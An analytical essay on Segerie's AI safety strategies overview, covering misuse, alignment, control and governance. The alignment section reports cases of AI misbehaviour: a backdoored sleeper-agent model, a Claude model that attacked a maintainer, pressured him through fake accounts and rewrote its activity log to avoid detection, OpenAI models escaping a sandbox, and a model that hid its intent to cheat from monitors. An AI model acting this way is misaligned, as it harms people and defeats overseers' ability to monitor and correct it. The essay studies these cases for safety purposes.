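# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's "AI Safety Strategies Landscape"

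## What is the overview, and how does it sort safety strategies?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* surveys proposed ways to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Segerie, who teaches AI safety in Paris, posted it on 9 May 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the discussion of AI risk. The overview groups safety measures by the kind of harm they address: misuse, in which people use AI for bad ends; misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend; and systemic risk, which arises from AI's interaction with society and has no single culprit. A fourth group contains measures that apply to all three.

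Segerie came to AI safety from mathematics and machine learning. According to the CV *Charbel-Raphaël Segerie* (2026), he took an engineering degree and a master's in machine learning, ran the AI safety unit of the French group EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024, and in 2022 started the Turing Seminar, a university course on AI safety that he still leads. He also co-authored a 2023 paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers people rate highly. The OECD's profile *Charbel-Raphael Segerie* lists him as director of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and founder of ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp for people new to the field. Segerie intended the overview as teaching material from the start. He posted it as the third chapter of a draft textbook, now the AI Safety Atlas, and thanked ML4Good participants for their feedback.

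In a note at the top, Segerie explains that he saw no major breakthrough in alignment over the previous year and wanted to consolidate what he knew. He also thought that a large class of strategies outside alignment was important and neglected, and that for misuse and systemic risks "we already have a pretty good idea of what could be done". He asks readers to point out any major blind spot.

Four terms are central to what follows. AI safety is the broadest, covering every way AI might cause harm and everything one might do about it. Alignment is narrower and aims to make a system's behavior fit the intentions, values and goals of the people who design or operate it. Control means using monitoring, physical or virtual barriers, or an off switch to restrain a system that acts against human interests anyway. Similarly, a bank tries to hire honest tellers but still counts the cash drawer. AI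 ethics, for Segerie, concerns the moral principles behind AI, including bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, and he mostly sets it aside.

By this definition, an AI system that faithfully helps its operator build a weapon is aligned. Segerie accepts this and states that alignment does not cover misuse or systemic risk, which is why the overview needs the other groups. The boundary with ethics is less clear. Segerie sets ethics aside but then begins his discussion of systemic risks with bias, which he had just listed under ethics. In the textbook version, CeSIA's *3.2 Definitions*, the ethics entry no longer includes bias and instead covers AI rights and social upheaval.

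### Why safety is hard

Before turning to strategies, Segerie explains why AI safety is hard. The field has no agreed paradigm. Some researchers expect a sudden AI takeover, others expect a slow loss of control, and many consider one another's research agendas hopeless. They can't settle these disagreements by looking inside the systems, because developers train models without knowing what algorithm the training produces. Engineers usually make software manageable by dividing it into parts they can check separately, but as of 2024 nobody had managed to do this with a deep neural network.

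Segerie uses the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" as an example of how developers can't fix a problem they don't know about. The string appeared in the data used to build GPT's tokenizer, which cuts text into units, but not in the data used to train the model. The model behaved erratically when users typed the string, and no one had thought to test for this.

Feedback on progress is weak too. A model's truthfulness is much harder to measure than its speed. RLHF makes chatbots better behaved, but Segerie warns that it may also create an illusion of alignment, making a deceptive system harder to spot. And if the worst failures appear only in more capable systems, GPT-4's good behavior is weak evidence that those systems will avoid them.

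Finally, nobody has a complete list of risks. Segerie thinks that no single scenario accounts for most of the probability, and that some appealing arguments have proved misleading. Alex Turner, lead author of a theorem on why AI agents would tend to seek power, now considers it a poor way to think about the question. People disagree even about what counts as a catastrophe. Segerie cites Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, who see little difference between raising a child who later shapes the economy and building AI that does so.

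These difficulties also limit the overview. Its scheme is built on a list of risks, so it can be no more complete than that list. Such poor feedback also makes it hard to rank strategies by their results, which may be why Segerie doesn't try.

The post's only reader comment is about the field's lack of a paradigm. Segerie had written that alignment research is a mix of agendas that "need more unity". A reader called alex replied that a mix is the best approach available when the risks are this uncertain and opinions this divided, because a broad range of research lets the field move resources quickly once it becomes clear where they are needed. Alex added that even shallow knowledge of many approaches helps show which ones don't work, and that science already wastes effort because researchers seldom publish negative results. I think the argument for variety is sound, but the comparison with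 science suggests that variety helps only if people report their failures, and in a field with weak feedback they may not know that they have failed.

That was the only comment. On 18 September 2025 the post had 34 points from reader votes, 12 of them from the Alignment Forum. Segerie's list of posts, *Charbel-Raphaël*, showed 20 posts on 4 October 2025, 13 of them with higher scores. The highest-scoring one, a 2023 attack on the case for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside models), had 331 points and 92 comments. Three other textbook chapters on the list had 15, 17 and 46 points, so this post's low score may reflect how the forum treats teaching material more than what readers thought of the piece.

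### The scheme

In the table, AGI means AI of roughly human ability across most tasks, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

| Group | Strategy | Gist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A. Monitored APIs | Keep dangerous models on the provider's servers and check who uses them, and for what |
| | B. Defense acceleration | Speed up technologies that favor defenders over attackers |
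| | C. Addressing risks from current AIs | Use laws and norms against harmful uses of models already in circulation |
| Alignment of AGI | A. Solving the alignment problem | Do the research needed to give AI systems the right goals |
| | B. AI control | Prevent serious harm even from a misaligned system |
| | C. Transparent thoughts | Build systems that reason in readable language |
| Superintelligence | D. Automating alignment research | Have AI systems work out how to align their successors |
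| | E. Safe-by-design systems | Replace today's opaque models with ones built on well-understood parts |
| | World coordination (F in the Atlas) | Agree worldwide not to build extremely risky models until there is consensus on how to make them safe |
| Systemic risks | No lettered strategies | Considerations on bias, value lock-in, mental health, the environment and human disempowerment |
| Transversal | A. AI governance | Change incentives and rules for developers |
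| | B. Organizational safety | Layer imperfect safeguards inside companies |
| | C. Safety culture | Make safety a shared norm, as in aviation |

The letters used to label the strategies don't indicate a ranking. They restart with each group, except that the superintelligence strategies continue the AGI series. The original post puts world coordination at the end of Strategy E without its own letter, but CeSIA's *3.5 ASI Safety* labels it Strategy F.

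The layout makes it easy to see that alignment is one part of safety, and that solving it would leave most of the table unaddressed. The row for systemic risks is also informative because it contains no strategies.

The boxes overlap. A halt to dangerous AI development appears under both superintelligence and governance, and limits on access to models appear under both misuse and governance. Control is placed under "alignment of AGI", although Segerie defines it as what one does when alignment fails. It fits poorly there partly because that box is named after a remedy rather than a harm, as the misuse box is.

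### Two other ways to sort

A year later, Google DeepMind published a classification that looks much like Segerie's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk, grouped by which remedies fit. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is meant broadly here. The reason for the harm must lie in the system or its training, whether or not the system could state it. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might burn out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

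Misuse, misalignment and structural risk closely match Segerie's three groups. The power line accident doesn't fit any of them, because nobody misused the system, its goals were fine, and one burnt-out line is hardly a systemic risk. Segerie does include remedies for this sort of accident under organizational safety, but the list of risks has no matching entry. Shah and colleagues include mistakes as a category but set it aside because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely.

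The classification of bias also depends on the question used to sort risks. Segerie treats bias as a systemic risk. Shah and colleagues count a model that rejects loan applicants from minority groups as an example of misalignment, because the fault lies inside the model, where its developers can look for it. Neither classification is wrong, but different people would handle the problem under each.

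Shah and colleagues also state that their areas are "not a categorization". Areas can overlap, and some risks may fall outside all of them. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. This is both misalignment and misuse, so they would apply the remedies for both. Segerie's groups would be easier to defend with the same disclaimer. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope as too hard for a developer to fix, since they often call for new norms or institutions. Segerie keeps them in scope but offers no lettered strategy for them, so neither document has much to offer on these risks. The two documents agree on much else, but this only modestly supports the grouping because both draw on the same earlier work on dangerous capabilities.

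BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, sorts plans differently in a list updated in June 2025. Its author read more than 50 AI safety plans, interviewed more than ten researchers, and grouped the results by who acts and what they are trying to achieve. In some plans, a trustworthy group, either an international coalition or a domestic company or government project, builds advanced AI first and uses it to make the world safer. Others rely on deterrence, either cooperative, through treaties and inspections, or hostile, through threats of sabotage. Others would prepare society to withstand powerful AI, on the assumption that it is coming. The remaining entries are to "muddle through" with many useful measures at once, or to combine several of these approaches.

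Segerie's strategies fall under different headings in this list. Defense acceleration becomes a plan for resilience, and world coordination becomes cooperative deterrence. Automated alignment research becomes something that a leading company does with its lead. That raises the question of whether one wants that company in the lead at all, which readers of the overview's table don't have to consider. Hostile deterrence has no row in the table. The closest match in the overview is a passage on "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which the first developer of an aligned AGI would stop everyone else from building an unaligned one.

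The overview as a whole would come closest to BlueDot's "muddle through", since it offers many partial measures and no single route to success. That is a respectable position for someone who doubts that anyone knows which approach will work, but it leaves a gap for readers who want to act. Monitored APIs, for instance, need a company to host the model, evaluators to judge how dangerous it is and, if the company is unwilling, a legislator to compel it. Segerie's table covers all of this in a single line. BlueDot matches routes to people, with technical researchers for building safe AI, political experts for deterrence and international work, and entrepreneurs for resilience. It also explains how routes can help one another, as when a credible threat of sabotage makes a treaty more attractive. But BlueDot's list is of little use to someone worried about a particular harm, such as deepfakes.

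Neither way of sorting the strategies ranks them by priority. The overview presents both control and safety culture as worthwhile, but gives no guidance on where additional funding should go.

### When one remedy feeds another risk

A less obvious drawback of sorting by risk is that it encourages readers to judge each measure only against the risk it is filed under. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment research may make catastrophic misuse more likely. They are writing about the field in general, not about Segerie, but their argument applies directly to the table.

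A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. But an aligned AGI does what its operators want, so whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the second danger in this dilemma follows from the meaning of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. They argue that an AI system is always aligned with some group, and that the people at risk are those outside it. If the group includes everyone whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside and Friederich's argument fails.

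They are gloomier about the remaining question, which is empirical. Without some alignment, they argue, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, because no one could get an unpredictable system to carry out a long plan. Techniques such as RLHF provide that predictability, and they work for anyone who can retrain the model, whatever their aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes misuse harder, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. The paper calls the matter "necessarily speculative" and examines only a few techniques. I still find the core of the argument hard to dismiss, and it applies especially to alignment as Segerie defines it, because his definition names only a system's "human operators or designers".

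They look for work that lowers one risk without raising the other, and do not conclude that alignment research should stop. Their candidates include AI control and robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behavior stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs. They expect even more from governance. Slower competition between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability and know-your-customer rules plausibly reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Segerie lists customer identity checks only under misuse, so on this view the table understates their value. The same view supports his transversal group, because much of what the two authors recommend would belong there.

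Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, releasing a powerful model makes misuse easier and aligned deployment harder to ensure, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. Segerie argues that keeping models on a few companies' servers limits misuse, but that a world dependent on one company's model is fragile and risks locking in that model's values. He discusses this tradeoff in the text, between monitored APIs and defense acceleration. The table has a group for measures that help against every risk, but no way to mark a measure that helps against the risk in its own row and worsens the risk in another.

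## Do we already know how to limit misuse and systemic risks?

In his opening note, Segerie claims to have a pretty good idea of what could be done about both misuse and systemic risks, but he later concedes that there are "no clear solutions" for systemic risks. He is right to concede this. His opening claim holds up fairly well for misuse if "could be done" is read literally, since the measures exist and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now runs several of them. But the central measure protects the public only until another developer makes an equally dangerous model freely available.

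### Keeping dangerous models on a server

Segerie's first strategy against misuse is the monitored API. The developer begins by testing the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with pathogens or cyberattacks, or copying itself to other computers. If the model shows any, it stays on the provider's servers, under access rules that Segerie likens to firearm regulation. The provider checks customers' identity cards and backgrounds, as banks do, and monitors their requests for suspicious patterns. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, pose as malicious users and try, without getting caught, to collect enough advice to do harm. The provider must also protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Segerie admits that stopping a nation-state could take extraordinary effort, but he considers the simpler measures technically feasible and thinks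 they mainly require willingness.

If a model is trained to refuse harmful requests and its weights are then published, a little further training removes the refusals. Segerie estimated the cost at a few hundred euros in 2024. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's select committee on China, put it at a few thousand dollars of computing for a leading Chinese model, which is still very little for a criminal group. Keeping a model on a provider's server is harder, but then nobody can retrain it without the provider's consent.

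Anthropic now sorts its cybersecurity customers much as Segerie proposed. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that organizations can apply for one of three tiers, each with fewer safeguards than the last. In a test on 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped every task for a customer without clearance, 46 for one in the defensive tier, and none for one cleared to stage mock attacks. For that last customer, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

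Much therefore depends on the vetting. An impostor who reached the second tier would not be refused help with these tasks, and impostors do try to gain access. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. Segerie worries about stolen weights, but developers can copy abilities this way without them. Strict safeguards also block honest users. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help.

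Segerie helped test the monitoring step in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), which evaluated five products that screen what users send to a chatbot. The tests used 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. In some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware, two of the products caught none of the plain requests. Some products flagged any prompt with jailbreak wording, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. No product got above 80% detection in every category.

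Asking a general-purpose model whether a prompt was harmful worked better. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports a small trial in which a vote among three such models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. Yet general-purpose models often answered questions that they classed as harmful in a separate prompt. These tests date from early 2025, and the researchers had no access to the monitors that big developers run in-house. Anthropic reports much better results for its own classifiers, which cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5% and used about 24% more computing. Monitoring can evidently work, but buyers can't assume that every product sold for it does. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a review for policymakers, Clifford judged none of the available methods "wholly reliable".

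### When someone publishes an equally capable model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also had strong cyberattack abilities. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for a competitor of Zhipu, so that comparison deserves some caution. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people use or modify the model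 once the weights were public.

Attackers already use open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Ordinary businesses also want open models for legitimate uses. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese ones for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committee found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with American systems, and that Chinese state support helps their developers sustain heavy losses. The willingness Segerie asks for therefore has to exist in China as well as in the United States. Without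 it, a monitored API provides only a delay, in this case about five months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do during it.

### Speeding up the defense

Segerie's own objection to keeping every powerful model behind an API is that the world could come to depend on one provider, which would hold enormous power and whose outages would affect everyone at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a related benefit in open-weight models, which a provider can't change or retire once they are in use.

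The alternative is defense acceleration, or d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized. This strategy assumes that some people will use open models for harm and aims to make attacks harder to carry out. Segerie suggests using AI to find security flaws in the world's open-source code before attackers do, and looking for similar gaps in the supply chain for biological weapons.

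All of this depends on whether defense can keep up with attack. In ordinary software, openness tends to help defense because more people can find and fix flaws. Segerie doubts this carries over to the most capable AI models, since nobody can patch a published recipe for a deadly virus. In 2024 he thought sharing frontier models had been clearly positive so far, but he wanted more research before anyone released a dangerous one, because a release can't be undone. He also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks most models too dangerous to publish are probably too dangerous to train, given how easily they might leak.

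Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes close to a trial of the code-searching idea. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners received Mythos Preview in April 2026 to scan their software, and Anthropic set out to add about 150 more in June. Finding flaws was relatively easy. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic counts at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and covers only discoveries, so it doesn't show how many flaws have been repaired.

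Anthropic's published record shows few repairs to open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis from a security company, counts 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. That percentage is unfairly low, because many of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) allow a fairer comparison. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had received about 5,100 reports that the record lists as genuine and distinct, and had fixed about 4% of them. In May, the share was about 6%, with 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a message on the security site Openwall (2026). Anthropic may not know of every patch, but repairs seem to be falling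 further behind the reports.

Part of the problem is that people still have to check what the AI finds. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It now sends unverified reports to some maintainers who ask for them, so people who were already busy have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. AI could also write the patches, but The Hacker News cites research showing that such patches can introduce new flaws.

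AI has so far sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them, which is a problem for a strategy that needs defenders to patch them before attackers exploit them. The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks, since VulnCheck knows of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers have exploited. Segerie's two strategies also seem less opposed than he suggests, because the project's defenders would have had no head start if Anthropic hadn't kept the model from everyone else.

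### Laws against harms already here

Neither approach does much about models already in wide circulation. Segerie's main example is sexual deepfakes, which people can make from a few photos with free software. He sees no purely technical remedy, because attackers have beaten every kind of protective noise researchers have tried adding to photos. So he turns to criminal penalties and rules that make platforms remove such material, along with watermarks, public education and research on detection.

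The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It fits Segerie's view that law is the main tool here, but it is far too new to show how effective it is. It will probably affect companies that sell such apps much more than people running free models at home, because the companies have customers and an address. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Legislators may find it easier to agree on one visible harm than on general precautions.

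### Advice on systemic risks

Segerie offers "considerations" on five systemic risks, but only those on bias include concrete steps for developers. They can filter and diversify the training data, then train the model further on examples of good answers. He calls these methods imperfect but solid, and complains that many developers dismiss the problem.

His advice on the other four is much less specific. Value lock-in means one set of values becomes entrenched, for instance because a dictator uses AI to stay in power. Segerie would avoid concentrating advanced AI in a few hands and develop it openly, perhaps through an international organization, but he doesn't explain how to do that without spreading dangerous models. For mental health, he suggests support and retraining for people who lose their jobs, and wants social media companies to address the harm they cause even if it lowers their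 profits. Under "societal alignment", he worries about an automated economy that consumes ever more resources, and proposes a carbon tax. Against disempowerment, in which people gradually hand their decisions to machines, he recommends AI that assists people instead of replacing them, and a public debate about how much to automate.

Much of this would suit almost any disruptive technology. Segerie twice remarks that his proposals are easier said than done, and explains that responsibility for these problems is spread so widely that solutions are hard to put into action. He thinks acknowledging the problems may be the most critical step for many of them. That is a fair account of where things stood, but it describes a field that had barely started, and readers who stopped at the opening note would be misled.

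### Measures against every risk

Because the risks are many and varied, Segerie adds measures that should help against all of them. He wants governance to buy time for safety work and get safety measures widely adopted. His list includes windfall clauses, under which AI companies would agree in advance to share the profits from AGI, giving them less reason to race. He also lists legal liability for developers, temporary halts, limits on distributing powerful models, and a shared high-security laboratory modeled on the physics center CERN, though he admits there is far from a consensus on the laboratory.

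American states have started with milder rules. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, describes three of them in its November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

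The main provisions of these laws require companies to write down their safety plans and report failures. They don't halt dangerous projects, share profits or compensate victims, so Segerie's stronger proposals remain untested.

Rules of this kind also depend on the people who carry them out, and a company that doesn't care about safety can go through an audit without changing anything. Segerie therefore wants a safety culture like aviation's, where nobody can build an airplane in a garage and fly passengers without audits and permits. He would promote it through open letters, staff training, university courses and an international body that assesses AI risk as the IPCC assesses climate change. He also calls for a large AI security industry. That industry seems to need outside testing as much as the developers do, since Mariaccia and colleagues found that hardly anyone independent had evaluated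 the prompt-screening products before their study.

Segerie recommends that companies have outside red teams, an internal audit team with a say in decisions, a chief risk officer, and plans for handling incidents. He expects each of these to fail sometimes and relies on the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%. If they always fail for the same reason, all three miss 10% of cases, and the second and third add nothing. Even if a common cause defeats all three in just 1% of cases, and they otherwise fail independently, with each still missing 10% overall, all three miss about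 1.1% of cases. That is more than ten times the rate for fully independent failures.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for such overlaps among seven alignment techniques. It examines which of seven conditions could defeat each technique, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a system that pretends to be aligned during training, or several systems that collude. Three techniques share almost all their weaknesses: RLHF, a version of RLHF in which an AI system gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are easy to add to today's training methods, and they would fail together largely because they all rely on those methods.

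Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two other techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a system that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and it compensates for most of debate's weaknesses. Neither technique solves the problem of a model that behaves well in training but badly in new situations. Only one of the seven techniques avoids this problem, a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for some time.

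These verdicts are based on reasoning rather than experiments, and some are shaky. For example, the paper's summary table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn, as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training.

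That supports Segerie's advice to combine different kinds of measures. However, his safeguards against misuse can all fail at once, because customer checks, access limits and monitoring require the weights to stay on the provider's server. AISI points out that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or withdraw the model.

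## What does it make of the plans for aligning advanced AI?

Segerie could point to existing measures against misuse, but for alignment he had only research plans. He reviewed five of them, thought none was ready, and argued that the world should hold off on extremely risky models until there is agreement on how to make them safe. That argument now matters more to him than the technical plans. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026), he writes that companies have never claimed to know how to align a superintelligence, and that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.

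### What a solution would need

Segerie lists five requirements that he thinks most alignment researchers accept. A solution must keep working as systems become more capable, and it must hold up in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack. It must be achievable with existing or foreseeable technology. It must deal with the many known difficulties before they show up in a critical system, though it can combine several techniques to do so. It must also have a low alignment tax, meaning little extra cost, delay or lost performance, because developers may not consider a method with a high tax. Most of the proposals he discusses do badly on feasibility, and he places them very low on NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity.

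Researchers disagree about two further requirements. One is that the developer could safely use the system for a pivotal act to stop its rivals. The usual example is to "burn all the GPUs in the world", the chips that train and run AI. Critics prefer a series of smaller steps, or think that even intending such an act is dangerous. The other requirement is solving the strawberry problem, which means getting an AI system to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes enormous capability, and stopping afterwards would show that people can direct the system. Alex Turner thinks this requirement is too strict, because a good reward system for an AI that does many useful tasks might be enough.

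Newcomers often suggest simpler answers, which Segerie rejects quickly. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid robots to harm people, but they don't define harm or cover conflicting instructions. Raising an AI system like a child would work only if the system had what evolution gave children, such as a readiness to learn social norms, and nobody knows how to build that. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data helps but isn't enough. Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy, learned to deceive despite a filtered dataset, and a system with internet access could look up what the filter removed.

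### Alignment research and control

Strategy A is to fund more alignment research, and to hold back work on capabilities if safety falls too far behind. Segerie judges RLHF and its variants too fragile to rely on alone. His main evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment shows that developers couldn't count on removing such behavior, though not that it arises by itself.

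Two years later, evidence came from a model that nobody had trained to misbehave. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts, Segerie adds that the model rewrote the record of its own activity when it looked likely to be caught. AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in its October 2026 report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful, but knowing this was evidently not enough to stop it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but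 they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had really improved.

Strategy B is AI control. Segerie thinks control is workable for systems near human level but probably won't scale to superintelligence, so it can complement alignment but not replace it. His view of systems near human level now looks optimistic about how well companies would carry out control. Segerie recounts that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal security test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so this was not a full test of control, but the isolation was supposed to work without them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the company still had to figure out how to secure such environments.

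### Reasoning that people can read

Strategy C is to build systems that reason in English, so that people or monitoring programs can check their thinking. It assumes that a language model can't work out a catastrophic plan in the single pass that produces each piece of text, so it would have to write some of the plan down. Segerie noted in 2024 that models' written reasoning did not represent their underlying thought process. He suggested training models to spell out every step, and warned against training that encourages them to hide their reasoning.

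The strategy soon became much more relevant, because OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and models that write out long reasoning before they answer became standard. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how faithful this reasoning was by slipping hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. However, copying a hinted answer takes very little thought, and a long and difficult plan would be harder to carry out without writing anything down.

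Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found some support for that more hopeful view in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. But when they penalized it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning its intention.

So written reasoning is useful for monitoring, provided developers don't train models to make it look good. But Anthropic has acknowledged accidentally training against its models' written reasoning more than once, which *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls a basic process failure that should be easy to avoid. Segerie also worries that developers will adopt models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and that the media won't understand why this is bad. His advice from 2024 has aged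 well, but it relies on developers' restraint, and they might deliberately switch to unreadable reasoning if it worked better.

### Having AI do the research

Segerie thinks that superintelligence probably needs a new approach altogether. Strategy D is to have AI find one. His example is OpenAI's Superalignment plan, which had three steps:

1. Train AI systems with human feedback, as developers already do with chatbots.
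2. Train AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research, which human researchers would then review.

OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher slightly better than humans and have it work out how to align its successors. Segerie calls this very underspecified and says it "is not a plan but a meta plan", because it describes how to get a solution without describing the solution. About a year after OpenAI published the plan, Redwood Research, a separate organization, worked out much of what it would take to use such a researcher safely. Segerie still preferred a public plan to none. That remains a fair point, since Google DeepMind's long 2025 safety paper leaves a plan for superintelligence out of its scope, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025).

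The leaders of the team behind the plan, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in the middle of May 2024. On 17 May, eight days after Segerie's post, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. Half a dozen sources said that the team never received it, according to press reporting that a reader quotes in Segerie's short posts. CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, the textbook version of these strategies, now describes the plan in the past tense.

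The idea looks much less speculative than it did. Segerie reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026. But in a post first drafted in March 2026, he complained that nobody was using AI at scale to replicate safety papers or test the field's predictions. He has since welcomed an initiative called Resolution, but thinks one such effort is not nearly enough.

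Segerie expects the first problem with using AI systems as safety researchers to be a flood of mediocre work that nobody can sort. He once co-directed an AI-written reference work on AI safety for policymakers, and a human had to check every entry. "AI Safety Strategies Landscape" had already raised this difficulty, asking how anyone would evaluate a thousand alignment plans written by an AI system. He doesn't expect sabotage to be the first problem, because safety papers are largely independent of one another and an AI system would struggle to build up damage across them.

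Segerie now suggests ways to measure the problem. In one, researchers would hide the numerical results of published safety papers and see whether a model could reproduce them from the question and the method. In another, a model would judge old grant applications, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the human funders. Both test whether AI can repeat or assess existing work. Judging a new alignment plan would be harder because researchers would have no known answer to compare it with.

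### Systems that are safe by design

Segerie's leading example of Strategy E is the Open Agency Architecture, which David "Davidad" Dalrymple proposed. Future language models would write the code for a highly realistic simulation of the world. People would then define safety constraints, such as states of the world that the AI system must never bring about. Developers would train the AI system in the simulation and use formal verification to prove mathematically that it would never break the constraints.

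A related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would extend the use of proofs to hardware, with chips that run only programs carrying proofs of their own safety.

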